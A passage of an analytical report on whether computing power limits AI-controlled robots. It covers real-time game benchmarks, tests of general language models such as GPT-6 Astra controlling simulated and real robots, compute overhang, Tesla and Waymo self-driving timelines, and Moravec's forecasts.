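*Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, the November 2026 study by Schneider and colleagues, is evidence that training can make *T* much smaller. They allowed only 50 to 400 tokens per step. Besides Snake, they used Frogger, another game about crossing traffic, and tested differently trained copies of their 4-billion-parameter model on a round trip across the road, which none had practised:

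| How the model practised | Won with 400 tokens per step | Won with 50 tokens per step | How it lost with 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a paused game | 49.2% | 0% | Always while still reasoning |
| With its reasoning cut off at the time limit | 97.2% | 24.2% | Always through a bad move |
| On a moving game, with fresh observations and a rising pace | 94.6% | 69.3% | 19.0% while still reasoning, 11.7% through a bad move |

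The third model won more often with 50 tokens than the first did with 400. The formula gives 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP for writing 50 tokens and 3.2 × 10¹² FLOP for writing 400. A different kind of training therefore cut the run-time compute for this task at least eightfold without changing the model's size.

Schneider and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time in Snake. Most of the gain came from practising on a moving game, which alone raised the reward to 0.55 with 50 tokens per step. Showing the model new observations while it reasoned raised the reward to 0.60, and gradually speeding up the game produced the remaining gain. They also tried AgileThinker with the model that had practised on a paused game, and it averaged only 18% on unfamiliar tasks. The low score may be due more to the small model and the very short time limits than to AgileThinker. They acknowledge that the gradual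 speeding-up requires control of the game's clock, which isn't possible in a real setting such as a kitchen.

Other researchers have measured time in real seconds rather than tokens. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 180 tasks in six games, including Mario and Tetris, and described the state of each game in text. GPT-6.1-sol took 19 seconds to respond, and a fast model called Jev took about half a second. When the games paused for GPT-6.1-sol, it did better than Jev in five of the six. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. *ROAR* (2026) reports a similar effect in multiplayer shooting games, where every model tested scored lower on average in real time.

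Speed alone was not enough either. The fastest model that Pan and colleagues tested responded in a quarter of a second and scored 7.42, while the best model, StartLux 27B, took 0.82 seconds and scored 16.62. The right balance between size and speed varied even among simple games. StartLux 27B outscored the smaller, faster StartLux 4B by 33 to 8 at Tetris but lost to it by 2 to 22 at Snake.

Pan and colleagues also used the slow model's reasoning without waiting for it. Between games, GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's mistakes, tested corrections on paused games and wrote instructions for Jev. After two rounds of this, Jev's score rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with no calls to GPT-6.1-sol during play. Computation done between games replaced some of the computation that would otherwise have had to meet a deadline.

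### Unfamiliar games that wait

The strongest models have much less trouble with an unfamiliar game when nothing moves until they act. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract, turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9%. In a run at its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

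Astra passed 9% of the live games in Gym-Anything-RT, the test by Aggarwal and Welleck, and 75% of the same games when they paused until it acted. That is a fairer measure of the effect of time than comparing the 9% with Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which uses different games. The ARC-AGI-3 score still suggests that Astra can work out unfamiliar rules very well when it has time. But ARC Prize cautions that its games have fixed, predictable rules and lack the complexity of the real world, so the score doesn't show whether Astra could cope with an unfamiliar kitchen, even if nothing in the kitchen changed while Astra decided what to do.

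The 99.9% score also depended on the software that connected Astra to the games, which kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories. With software that let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write, its best score was 62.7%. Across the games that Astra solved with both versions at the same reasoning setting, the first version used 49% fewer tokens in total, so changing the software alone can cut *T* by about half.

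### One number or a curve

How fast a given model must be on a given set of games depends on how often it has to succeed. Slowing a game by a factor of 16 gives a model about as much extra time as making the model 16 times as fast. The Gym-Anything-RT results therefore suggest that Astra would pass about half of the live games at 16 times its current speed, and only 9 percentage points more at 64 times. Even the 64-fold speedup would not meet a 70% requirement, although Astra passes more than 70% of the games when they pause until it responds.

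How much reasoning is worth doing also depends on the pace. Longer reasoning barely helped Astra at normal speed, but it raised the pass rate from 42% to 57% at a sixty-fourth of normal speed. A faster chip therefore changes how many tokens are worth using per decision.

The run-time threshold therefore varies with the speed of the task, the required reliability and the design of the system. Generating movements together instead of one at a time made π0 about a hundred times as fast, so a threshold figure that doesn't specify the design could be wrong by a similar factor.

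The calculation is still useful for assessing a particular design. It can show, for example, that a 7-billion-parameter model will not generate 100 tokens 83 times a second on H100s by ordinary methods. But it can't show that the task is impossible, because another design might need far fewer tokens or a much smaller model. Forecasters have to guess at the requirement, because nobody has yet built a system that can fry an egg in an unfamiliar kitchen, and so nobody knows how many tokens it takes to decide what to do next while doing so.

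## What happens when general models control robots

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it demonstrated the model using office software and designing 3D objects. The following week, a member of the company's robotics staff connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and had it copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that the painting was remarkably good after five iterations.

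A robot controlled by Astra is a useful case for the argument about compute because Astra was trained with the compute of a frontier model, but the robot responds very slowly. If speed is the main thing it lacks, it should do well on tasks where its surroundings stay the same until it acts and badly on tasks where they keep changing.

### Four ways to control a robot

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, gave twelve language models control of several machines, including a pendulum, a simulated four-legged robot, a simulated humanoid and a simulated robot arm. Anthropic published the study in July, so the models in it are older than Astra. Depending on the machine, they had up to four means of control:

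- **Direct control.** The model chooses each force or movement itself.
- **Code.** The model writes a program that turns sensor readings into commands, and the program runs the robot.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The model designs a reward and a small network, trains the network by trial and error, and lets it run the robot.
- **Supervision.** A ready-made controller moves the joints, and the model steers it or edits the movements it proposes.

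Direct control requires by far the most speed. Balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, the rate used in the calculations above. Models that answered without reasoning produced 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. At high reasoning settings, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds per turn, which is 1,200 to 5,000 times too slow. A model that writes a program to control the robot doesn't need this speed, because the program handles the real-time reactions.

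Berman and colleagues paused the simulator between model calls in the pendulum and legged-robot tasks to test what the models could do if they were fast enough. Even with the pauses, Opus 4.6 could keep the four-legged robot balanced under direct control but couldn't make it stand up. No model got the humanoid up from a collapsed position, so faster chips alone would not have been enough for that task.

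The models did better with code. Three versions of Claude wrote programs that balanced the four-legged robot for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stable balance. General models can program robots quickly, even though they are slow at steering them. In a separate experiment with a robot dog, Anthropic found that Opus 4.7, working alone, finished a set of tasks about 20 times faster than the fastest team of people had less than a year earlier. It still struggled to move a beach ball precisely.

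Berman and colleagues let the simulator run while the robot arm waited for the model's next command, since an arm bolted to a table doesn't fall over. The models attempted 40 kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove, by moving the gripper step by step. After each movement, they received camera images and readings from the gripper's force sensors. Success rates ranged from 0% to 5.5%, with the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeding in 11 of 200 attempts.

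Slowness probably explains few of those failures, because the plate doesn't move. Spatial information made a much larger difference. On ten of the tasks, the researchers gave the models a cursor to move over the gripper camera's image, which identified the object at that point and its distance. Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32%. In the navigation tests, telling a model which way the robot was facing helped in every configuration. Extra reasoning rarely made much difference in any of the tests.

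Models made the same kind of mistakes when they controlled a real four-legged robot. Opus 4.6 recognised a small bin but wrongly concluded that it was safely to the left, and the robot walked into the bin and dragged it a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and steered the robot towards the door until someone stopped it. Greater speed alone would not have prevented either mistake, because both models misjudged where things were.

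### With demonstrations and time to spare

In October, a joint research team ran a broader test of Astra, with two generous allowances. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) covers 12 sets of simulated tasks for arms, humanoids, wheeled robots and robotic hands.

The first allowance was access to the demonstrations used to train specialised robot models. Before each test, Astra used them to prepare a package of notes, reference movements, pictures and small programs for itself. The researchers then froze the package, and Astra's parameters never changed. The second allowance was up to ten times the usual number of action steps, so that Astra could detect a mistake and try again.

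With demonstrations to study and programs to calculate arm positions, Astra succeeded more than 95% of the time on SIMPLE, a set of humanoid tasks, and on the LIBERO family of tasks, from which Berman and colleagues had adapted their kitchen. It reached 81.9% on RoboDojo, which includes a lot of precise two-armed work. Comparing these results with July's 5.5% overstates Astra's advantage, because the earlier models had neither aid.

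Much of Astra's success came from the demonstrations and extra steps it was given. On four SIMPLE tasks, demonstrations raised its success rate from 70.8% to 90.8% within the usual step limit. On RoboDojo, the extra steps roughly tripled its success rate. Demonstrations helped less the more a task differed from what they showed. Astra did worst on the group of RoboDojo tasks that had no demonstrations of their own, which is the group most like an unfamiliar kitchen.

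Astra's computation averaged 55 minutes on RoboDojo, where the usual step limits correspond to between 8 and 76 seconds of robot motion. For the computation to take no longer than the motion, Astra would have to run roughly 40 to 400 times as fast. It was also slow on easy tasks. On LIBERO-Long++, where it succeeded more than 97% of the time within the usual limit, each attempt took nearly an hour and used about a million tokens, which cost around a dollar. The delays didn't affect the scores because the simulators paused while Astra computed.

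An obvious way to save time is to let a small, fast model do most of the work, as in the planner-and-controller design described earlier. The researchers tried this on RoboDojo with π0.5, after training it further on the tasks:

| Who controls the robot | Success |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% |
| Astra sets goals, π0.5 carries them out unchecked | 5.8% |
| Astra alone | 15.6% |
| Astra reviews π0.5's movements, four at a time | 25.8% |
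| Astra reviews π0.5's movements and has studied demonstrations | 54.2% |

Having Astra only set goals took less compute, but the pair did no better than π0.5 alone. The pairing worked when Astra checked the movements before the robot made them, but the large model then had to keep running, which left little of the hoped-for saving in compute. The best combination used about seven times as many tokens as the one above it in the table. A better small controller might need less checking, but π0.5 evidently needed a lot on tasks this hard.

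### On real robots

The same team then connected Astra to eight real robots without giving it any demonstrations. People wrote it a description of each robot, with details such as joint limits and camera positions, and for some robots they also suggested where to grip. The time limit was usually one hour of wall-clock time. An operator held an emergency stop throughout.

| Task | Successes |
|---|---|
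| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Walking, turning and stopping (humanoid) | 3 of 3 |
| Picking up and dropping an object (humanoid) | 2 of 3 |
| Folding cloth (one of the robot arms) | 2 of 4 |
| Navigation and search (wheeled robot) | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug (three robots) | 0 of 11 |

The samples are small, but the difference in results between placing a rigid object and inserting a plug is too large to be luck. Neither task has a deadline, so Astra's slowness can't be the main reason it never inserted the plug. The result fits Brooks's argument about missing touch, although badly placed cameras or imprecise movements could also explain it.

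Astra's performance depended a lot on its camera view. When it tried to put a flower in a vase with a single arm, the wrist camera didn't show the mouth of the vase, and the flower ended up beside it. On a robot with two arms, Astra moved the free arm until its camera showed the vase, then put the flower in. Robots that learn from demonstrations would rarely learn to do this, because their human operators can see the vase without moving a camera. Astra's use of the free arm is some of the best evidence that a general model can cope with a situation nobody prepared it for.

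Astra was less resourceful with robotic hands. It failed all three attempts to grasp things with one pair, but succeeded in all three after a person wrote out the basic grasps.

On the humanoid, Astra spent about 90% of each run computing, and a single attempt to move an object took more than an hour. The robot didn't fall over because separate controllers handled its balance and joints at high speed. These small, existing programs had to meet the requirement of 83 commands a second, so Astra didn't have to close the gap that Berman and colleagues measured. This helps people building robots, but makes it harder to derive a compute threshold from the speed of human reflexes.

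However, slowness did cause physical problems. Both attempts to have a wheeled robot collect flowers ended when its torso overheated. Unlike in simulation, each extra attempt on a real robot wears the motors and takes up the time of the person holding the emergency stop.

### An egg that kept cooking

To test a model in an environment that keeps changing while the model computes, the team built a simulated flat in which heat flows from burner to pan to food. They had Astra control a two-armed robot without any demonstrations and gave it requests a resident might make, such as having breakfast ready before they leave for work.

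In one run, Astra watched an egg through the robot's head camera and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. The decision took 8 seconds, but the burner didn't go off until about 90 seconds after the egg had set, and by then the egg had charred.

Of these tests, this one comes closest to the egg in a strange kitchen. Astra recognised the right moment and chose the right action, but it acted too late and failed. The decision took 8 seconds of the 90-second delay. Astra presumably spent the other 82 seconds getting a hand to the control and turning it, with more computation along the way. A much faster model would probably have saved the egg.

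A model that allowed for its own slowness might also help, just as a cook who needs a minute and a half to reach the hob starts walking before the egg is cooked. The researchers observe that Astra reasons as though nothing changes while it is thinking. Schneider and colleagues got gains by training a small model on a game that keeps moving, which suggests that training could correct this without a faster chip.

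The team also proposes a way to score such tasks that accounts for time. In their breakfast example, toast alone scores 0.5, toast with an egg 0.8, and toast, egg and coffee 1. The breakfast keeps its full value for 15 minutes, when the resident has to leave, and is worth nothing by 30 minutes. The robot must also shut the fridge within one minute of opening it and turn off an empty burner within two. The work is a prototype so far, and the team describes a handful of runs without reporting a success rate.

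They conclude that Astra has "largely crossed the threshold of embodied competence" but not that of "practical embodied intelligence". Both thresholds refer to performance, not an amount of compute. Competence means working out what a robot should do and getting it done on established tests. Practical intelligence also requires doing it reliably, at a reasonable speed and cost, in an environment that does not pause and where no demonstrations are available.

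The second half of the verdict is easy to accept, but the first half is a little generous because Astra's highest scores depended on demonstrations, extra attempts and a paused clock, none of which are available in an open environment. The strongest support for the first half is probably that Astra, controlling real robots, put 17 rigid objects in the right place without demonstrations or pausing the clock.

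### Newer models

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested it on ten household and light industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid that had 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model got five practice attempts at a task and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

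GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. It succeeded every time at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none put any laundry in the washing machine.

Dishes and laundry lie still, so the models would probably have failed at these tasks whether or not the simulator paused while they computed. For the same reason, the 61 successes are weak evidence of an ability to act under time pressure. The conveyor and water-pouring tasks might be exceptions, since water keeps flowing from a tilted kettle.

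GPT-6.2 Astra also does better than GPT-6 Astra on real robots. The robotics company XDOF has a test in which a two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks 30 times each. According to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the average success rate was 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra and 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The new model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no AI had done on this test before. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt 143 times. Soft objects had been one of Astra's weak points in October, so a new model was able to overcome at least some of its limitations with the same sort of robot.

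### What faster inference would fix

Making a model faster shortens only the time it spends computing, which was about 90% of each run on the humanoid. If Astra had answered instantly, an hour-long attempt to move one object across a table would still have taken six minutes. Most of the remaining time is robot motion, including movements that correct earlier ones.

A robot can lose more time to failed attempts than to slow ones. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model fully finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, a test on real robots. It uses about 30 minutes and $115 of tokens for each task it completes. Playground calculates that if the model finished nine in ten, each completed task would take about 3 minutes and $12 of tokens, "purely by failing less". An attempt must therefore take around three minutes, and failed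 attempts take up the rest of the half hour. Better judgement that raised the success rate this much would save as much time as a model nine times as fast.

A robot can also be slow because the model controlling it lacks information. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article from the Chinese outlet 新智元, describes a simulated test in which researchers removed parts of the system around a model one at a time. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%. The model also had to make about twice as many planning decisions (an average of 35.6, up from 16.7), which raised the average time from 32.5 minutes to 58.

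In the same test, a model recognised a cooking pot but picked it up awkwardly and failed. When the researchers added an instruction to hold the pot by the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. Astra solved all four versions of a block-fitting puzzle when it had a record of its earlier actions, but only two without one. In the two it failed, it picked up the block and then kept trying to place it the same way.

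Nobody has rerun the failures in the October study with a faster model, but the circumstances usually suggest what would have happened:

| What went wrong | Would a faster model have avoided it? |
|---|---|
| The egg charred before the burner was off | Probably. The decision was right but late |
| A robot's torso overheated on a long job | Probably. A shorter run gives the motors less time to heat up |
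| A sink overflowed while the robot pushed a tap handle that it needed to turn | Perhaps. It could have tried more things before the water reached the rim, but it kept repeating the same push |
| A fridge stood open for nearly eight minutes while the robot carried fruit | No. Astra had lost track of the door, though it would have finished with the fruit sooner |
| A cup tipped over and spilled its contents | No. The simulator was waiting for Astra at the time |
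| Astra took a mug for hung because its handle overlapped the peg in the camera image | No. The simulator was waiting here too |
| Astra never inserted a plug | Probably not. Nothing about the task was urgent |

Speed might still help indirectly, by leaving time for more attempts. Allowing ten times as many steps roughly tripled Astra's success on RoboDojo in simulation, and a model ten times as fast could fit many more steps into an hour on a real robot. This would help most where a mistake does no lasting harm, but it couldn't undo a spilled drink. It also wouldn't have helped with one jigsaw, where Astra assessed all four pieces as in place, then recognised that the task wasn't finished, and kept adjusting the pieces until it had pulled them apart.

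The table may understate the importance of speed. A slow robot can do almost every task in these studies, partly because researchers avoid tasks it couldn't do. Apart from the unfinished breakfast test, the studies include hardly anything that burns, boils over or rolls off a counter. Astra's poor results on the live games in Gym-Anything-RT probably predict how it would perform in a busy kitchen better than any of its robot scores do.

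## Whether capability follows quickly once the compute exists

A compute threshold helps predict when robots will become competent only if competence arrives soon after the compute. Two forecasters who agree on how much compute is needed can still disagree by decades on the date if one expects engineers to find the right software within two years and the other expects them to take thirty.

### The case for a short wait

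The expectation of a short wait rests on three premises:

1. Computing power is the last missing input. By the time it becomes affordable, the data, the robot bodies and the basic theory exist or are easy to get.
2. Many teams are looking for a method that works, so one of them will succeed soon even if most fail.
3. Cheap hardware makes each attempt quicker and cheaper, so the search speeds up.

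People who think data, hands or algorithms are scarce reject the first premise. Epoch AI's finding that the largest robot models are trained with about 1% of the compute used for frontier models also counts against it.

The second premise is more plausible. Steven Byrnes, who estimated that a gaming PC could run a human-level mind, points out that people do far more experiments on small computing clusters than on the largest ones. A start-up or a university group could therefore find an important new algorithm first. Moravec's remark about lottery tickets also supports the premise, but only if research teams try different approaches. Many robotics teams now train vision-language-action models, and ten teams scaling up the same recipe are less likely to find a new one than ten that disagree about how to proceed.

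The third premise holds for experiments that take place inside a computer. With four times as many chips, a month-long training run takes about a week. But a robot arm takes just as long to fold a shirt however many chips are available, and someone has to crumple the shirt again before the next trial. More computing can replace such trials only where simulators are realistic, and they often aren't realistic for handling objects.

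### Hardware that is already installed

In the compute-overhang version of the argument, companies install the chips for other purposes before anyone finds the method. Whoever finds it can immediately run it on as many machines as they can rent, so the new ability spreads much faster than it would if factories had to build the chips first.

Epoch AI's research collection *AI scaling* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, if a discovery comes two years later, about six times as much new capacity will be going on sale each quarter. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so even a leading laboratory would have room to expand. But existing chips are already in use, and Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than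 the capacity to produce them. The owner of a new method would have to outbid existing users, which should be possible if the method does a person's job for less than that person's wage.

For physical work, the overhang covers only part of what a machine needs. New software can reach a data centre in seconds, but it can't supply missing hardware such as an arm. Network delays also make a distant data centre too slow for the fastest reactions, so many robots would need a good enough chip on board.

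Some people conclude from the overhang that it would be safer to invent powerful algorithms soon, before more chips accumulate. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that shorter timelines would probably make for a slower takeoff, "due to less of a compute overhang". Byrnes objects that it is too late for this, because the overhang already exists if one gaming card can run a human-level scientist. People had apparently bought about 130,000 of the cards in question by early 2023, far more than any government could easily track.

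Byrnes's objection doesn't refute the overhang, and even implies a larger one. Its weak point is timing, because his estimate applies about three years after the method becomes widely known, when engineers have had time to make it efficient. The first version might need thousands of times as much compute, in which case the number of chips in the world at the time of discovery would affect how fast the method spread. More chips would also allow more copies. Byrnes would probably reply that a few copies are enough to worry about, because he thinks the main question is whether a machine can do something catastrophic at all, such as making a pandemic virus.

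### Tesla's four million computers

Tesla tried something close to a deliberate overhang. It sold cars with a computer that it said was good enough for full self-driving, and planned to supply the software later. If the plan had worked, millions of cars could have become driverless soon after downloading an update.

Tesla told buyers in 2016 that all its new cars had "full self-driving hardware" (Electrek, 2026). The computer in those cars did not deliver full self-driving, and according to Electrek (2025), Tesla replaced it in existing cars with a third-generation computer, Hardware 3 (HW3). Tesla introduced HW3 in 2019 with the same promise. Some owners paid an additional $8,000 to $15,000 for the self-driving software, according to 新浪汽车's *马斯克宣布允许特斯拉HW3老车主转移FSD* (2026).

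In January 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, admitted that HW3 was not powerful enough for unsupervised driving and said Tesla would offer replacements. That October the company's finance chief partly retracted this, saying Tesla had "not completely given up" on HW3. Musk repeated the admission in April 2026. The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk just made an admission about Tesla* reports that he called memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip reads its memory, the "chokepoint", and proposed small factories in major cities to install new computers and cameras.

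At the shareholder meeting of 3 December 2026, Musk gave a new explanation for the shortfall of HW3, the computer in about 4 million Teslas. Until then, Tesla had attributed it to driving needing more computation than expected. According to 凤凰网's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026), Musk said that HW3 has only about an eighth of the effective memory bandwidth of its successor, AI4, although Tesla had designed for a threefold gap. He blamed a part of the chip that another company had designed and said it looked like a hardware defect. He agreed that owners could transfer their software to a newer car and get a discount on it, but he didn't say how large the discount would be or when it would start.

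Tesla's published memory bandwidth is 68 gigabytes a second for an HW3 chip and 224 for an AI4 chip. An eighth of the AI4 figure is 28, about 40% of the published HW3 figure. If a driving model uses one byte per parameter and the chip has to read the whole model for each of ten decisions a second, the model can have at most 2.8 billion parameters at 28 gigabytes a second. The limit would be 6.8 billion at HW3's published bandwidth and about 22 billion at AI4's. A threshold in FLOP/s would have missed the problem Musk describes because it doesn't measure memory bandwidth.

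The defect cannot be the whole reason for the delay, because cars with AI4 don't drive themselves unsupervised for their owners either. Version 15 of the software, which Tesla began releasing on 21 November, still requires the driver to watch the road. Tesla says AI4 is good enough for unsupervised driving, but Electrek (2026) found that Tesla had already shipped one revision of AI4 and announced another for 2027. AI4 may be sufficient and the software late, or AI4 may also be too weak.

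Outsiders faced the same ambiguity with Tesla's HW3. Until 2025, anyone who accepted Tesla's claim would have concluded that sufficient hardware had existed since 2019 and that the method was behind. In fact the hardware was insufficient, at least for any method Tesla could find. While an ability is still missing, outsiders can't tell whether the compute threshold was underestimated or the method is slow to follow, so the assumption that capability follows quickly is hard to test.

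Tesla's own taxis have got further than its customers' cars. The Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, went into service in Austin in September. 钛媒体's *让人类交出方向盘* counts 476 Tesla robotaxis of all types registered in Texas by the 22nd of that month. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports that staff still move stuck vehicles remotely, and that the software to let owners do so isn't finished. Lambert's *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (2026) reports that Tesla aims to allow unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, but only in cars added to its robotaxi fleet and only within that fleet's small service zones.

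### Waymo and the last one per cent

Waymo runs its own taxis and did not have to choose a computer before it knew what its software would need. According to Oh of Sherwood News, its paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in March 2026, doubling every six or seven months. At that pace it would pass a million a week before the end of 2026, and Waymo (2025) said it was on a path to do so.

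Growth has since slowed, or Waymo has been slower to announce it. In mid-November the company still reported over half a million trips a week. The forecasting site FutureSearch estimates the true figure at 550,000 to 700,000, because the fleet and its mileage kept growing. It considers a million trips a week by the end of the year highly unlikely.

Freeways are one obstacle. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after several had driven into active construction zones. The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped its freeway rides nationwide. The same month it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers 2026,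 *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

Waymo's cars had driven 171 million miles by the end of 2025, so these mistakes come after a lot of practice. They look more like misreadings of an unusual scene than slow reactions, so a car that computed twice as fast would probably still have made most of them.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion with Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years earlier. People thought they could extrapolate to 99.99%, but it proved very hard to predict how long that would take.

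Going from 99% to 99.99% reliability means eliminating 99 of every 100 remaining failures, which become harder to find as they become rarer. If a car fails on one trip in a million, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trips is (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3 million. An operator therefore needs about 3 million trips without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. A test fleet making 1,000 trips a day would need more than eight years to complete them. Waymo now makes that many trips in about six weeks, but only because it already has a large service. Cheaper chips shorten the process if simulated trips can replace real ones, but a simulator may omit the unusual situations that matter.

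Developers can also judge a system reliable too early. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, launched a commercial service in San Francisco in 2022 and took its cars off the streets the following year after its handling of an accident (Fortune, 2024).

Part of the disagreement about how long driverless cars took comes from mixing up four dates:

| Stage | Waymo's taxis | Cars that Tesla has sold |
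|---|---|---|
| Hardware available | Unclear, but no later than the start of reliable service | Tesla said 2016, then 2019, and was wrong both times; AI4 may be enough |
| First demonstration | Experimental cars drove long distances in the mid-1990s; Waymo handled about 99% of cases by about 2016 | Tesla's own Cybercabs entered service in September 2026 |
| Reliable operation | About 2024 in cities; in dispute on freeways | Not yet |
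| Wide deployment | Under way, with about 4,500 cars | Not before the second quarter of 2027, and then in limited zones |

The lag from demonstration to reliable service was therefore about eight years or about thirty, depending on which demonstration one counts. Some of the thirty years may have been a wait for better computers. Measuring the lag after the hardware arrived requires knowing when the hardware became good enough, which is the most uncertain date in this history.

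Even a working, inexpensive robot can spread slowly. Starship's delivery robots are boxes on wheels that carry lunches at four miles an hour. Six years before the conversation with Cotra, Lee watched them and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that the need for repairs and human help, along with thin profit margins, slowed their spread. He doesn't think they needed a major hardware breakthrough.

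### Checking Moravec's dates

Several of Moravec's forecasts, which predate driverless taxis, have reached their target dates. In 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could link a million single-chip computers in about ten years, giving a combined 10¹² operations a second, his estimate for the brain at the time. Nobody funded the effort. By the end of the 1970s he expected a supercomputer of that power in about 20 years, if people worked on it as hard as the weapons laboratories worked on their own supercomputers.

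Supercomputers did reach that speed by the late 1990s. In 2004, Moravec noted that Virginia Tech had spent about $6 million to connect 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that exceeded 10¹³, his 1980s estimate for the brain. Neither advance produced a humanlike robot. By then Moravec had raised his estimate again, and he pointed out that robotics researchers couldn't use the supercomputers, so he could fairly say that nobody had tested whether that much compute was enough. Still, a forecaster who took either of the earlier figures as sufficient and expected humanlike robots soon afterwards would have been badly wrong.

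His forecast for cheap hardware has been more accurate. He expected a $1,000 computer to match his final estimate by about 2030. A high-end gaming card had roughly that much computing power by 2023, although the card alone cost more than $1,000. His forecast for robots runs to about 2048, so it has not failed yet.

For one skill whose compute needs Moravec estimated, capability followed the hardware within about five years. In 1998, when robotics programs had about 500 MIPS, he expected a coarse three-dimensional sense of the surroundings to need 1,000 MIPS, which he equated with the brainpower of a guppy. By 2004 the company Seegrid was building vehicles that navigated by sight, using about 1,000 MIPS on board.

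The ability to find objects in a cluttered bin took longer to arrive. Moravec estimated that this would take 10,000 MIPS, which researchers would have had between 2002 and 2007 at the rates of progress he described. Robots that pick varied items in warehouses were in production use by February 2026, according to Rivière and Denain, and may have been for some years. So the lag could be anything up to about two decades. Moravec's figure covered only finding the object, but a warehouse robot also has to grasp it without dropping or crushing it. His estimate was probably about right for the part of the task that programmers already understood.

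### Could general models overtake robot models?

The driverless-car record might be a poor guide if progress now comes from general-purpose models. Amelia Michael argues that frontier models, the most capable of these, could suddenly overtake the models that robotics companies train for their own machines.

At present, Michael writes, progress in frontier models is only loosely connected to progress in robot models. Many robot models contain a small vision-language model that interprets the instruction and identifies the objects. The one in π0 has 3 billion parameters, and the one in Helix, a model from the robot maker Figure, has 7 billion. Once this component can reliably tell a cup from a plate, a more capable one doesn't necessarily improve how the arm moves.

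Michael describes two ways this could change. A frontier model might control the robot itself, perhaps with small, fast controllers for each movement. Or it might help researchers train much better robot models. It could build simulators that model friction accurately, work out from ordinary videos which movements a robot would have to make, or invent a better training method. If it did any of these well enough, robotics companies might no longer need to collect large amounts of new data. Scaling laws fitted to today's robot models would then underestimate how fast robots could improve, because they would describe a method companies had stopped using.

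Events in 2026 support the first route. General models went from failing nearly every kitchen task in Anthropic's July study to handling real objects by the autumn, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate on XDOF's tests within two months. These gains did not require better robots. They are a small-scale example of an overhang, because new software made better use of robot arms that already existed.

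Speed still limits the first route. The second route avoids this problem because a slow model can spend weeks designing a fast one. GPT-6.1-sol did something similar on a small scale when it coached a quicker model between games. But Michael observes that coding agents have not yet dramatically accelerated robotics, which may mean that progress requires real-world data that can only be collected slowly and tediously. Michael also allows that ordinary scaling of robot models might succeed first.

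If frontier models do overtake, they will shorten some stages more than others. A better simulator could bring forward the first robot that fries an egg in an unfamiliar kitchen, perhaps by years. It would help less in showing that the robot leaves the gas on less than once in a million uses of the stove, unless people trusted the simulator enough to accept its results in place of real trials.

### Building enough robots

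Wide deployment also requires enough robots. *How fast could robot production scale up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, April 2026) estimates plausible production rates from the growth of comparable products, the time it takes to build factories, and the supply of components. It covers humanoids, four-legged robots, arms, wheeled robots and drones. If a general model can operate any of these, its deployment doesn't have to wait for humanoids.

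Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with human abilities to between 100 million and a billion affordable, repairable robots. Cotra replies that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year. She thinks these robots' main weakness is cognitive, so better software would have bodies to run on from the first day. She also asks Lee whether one should simply extrapolate once the bodies are good enough and production is doubling every year.

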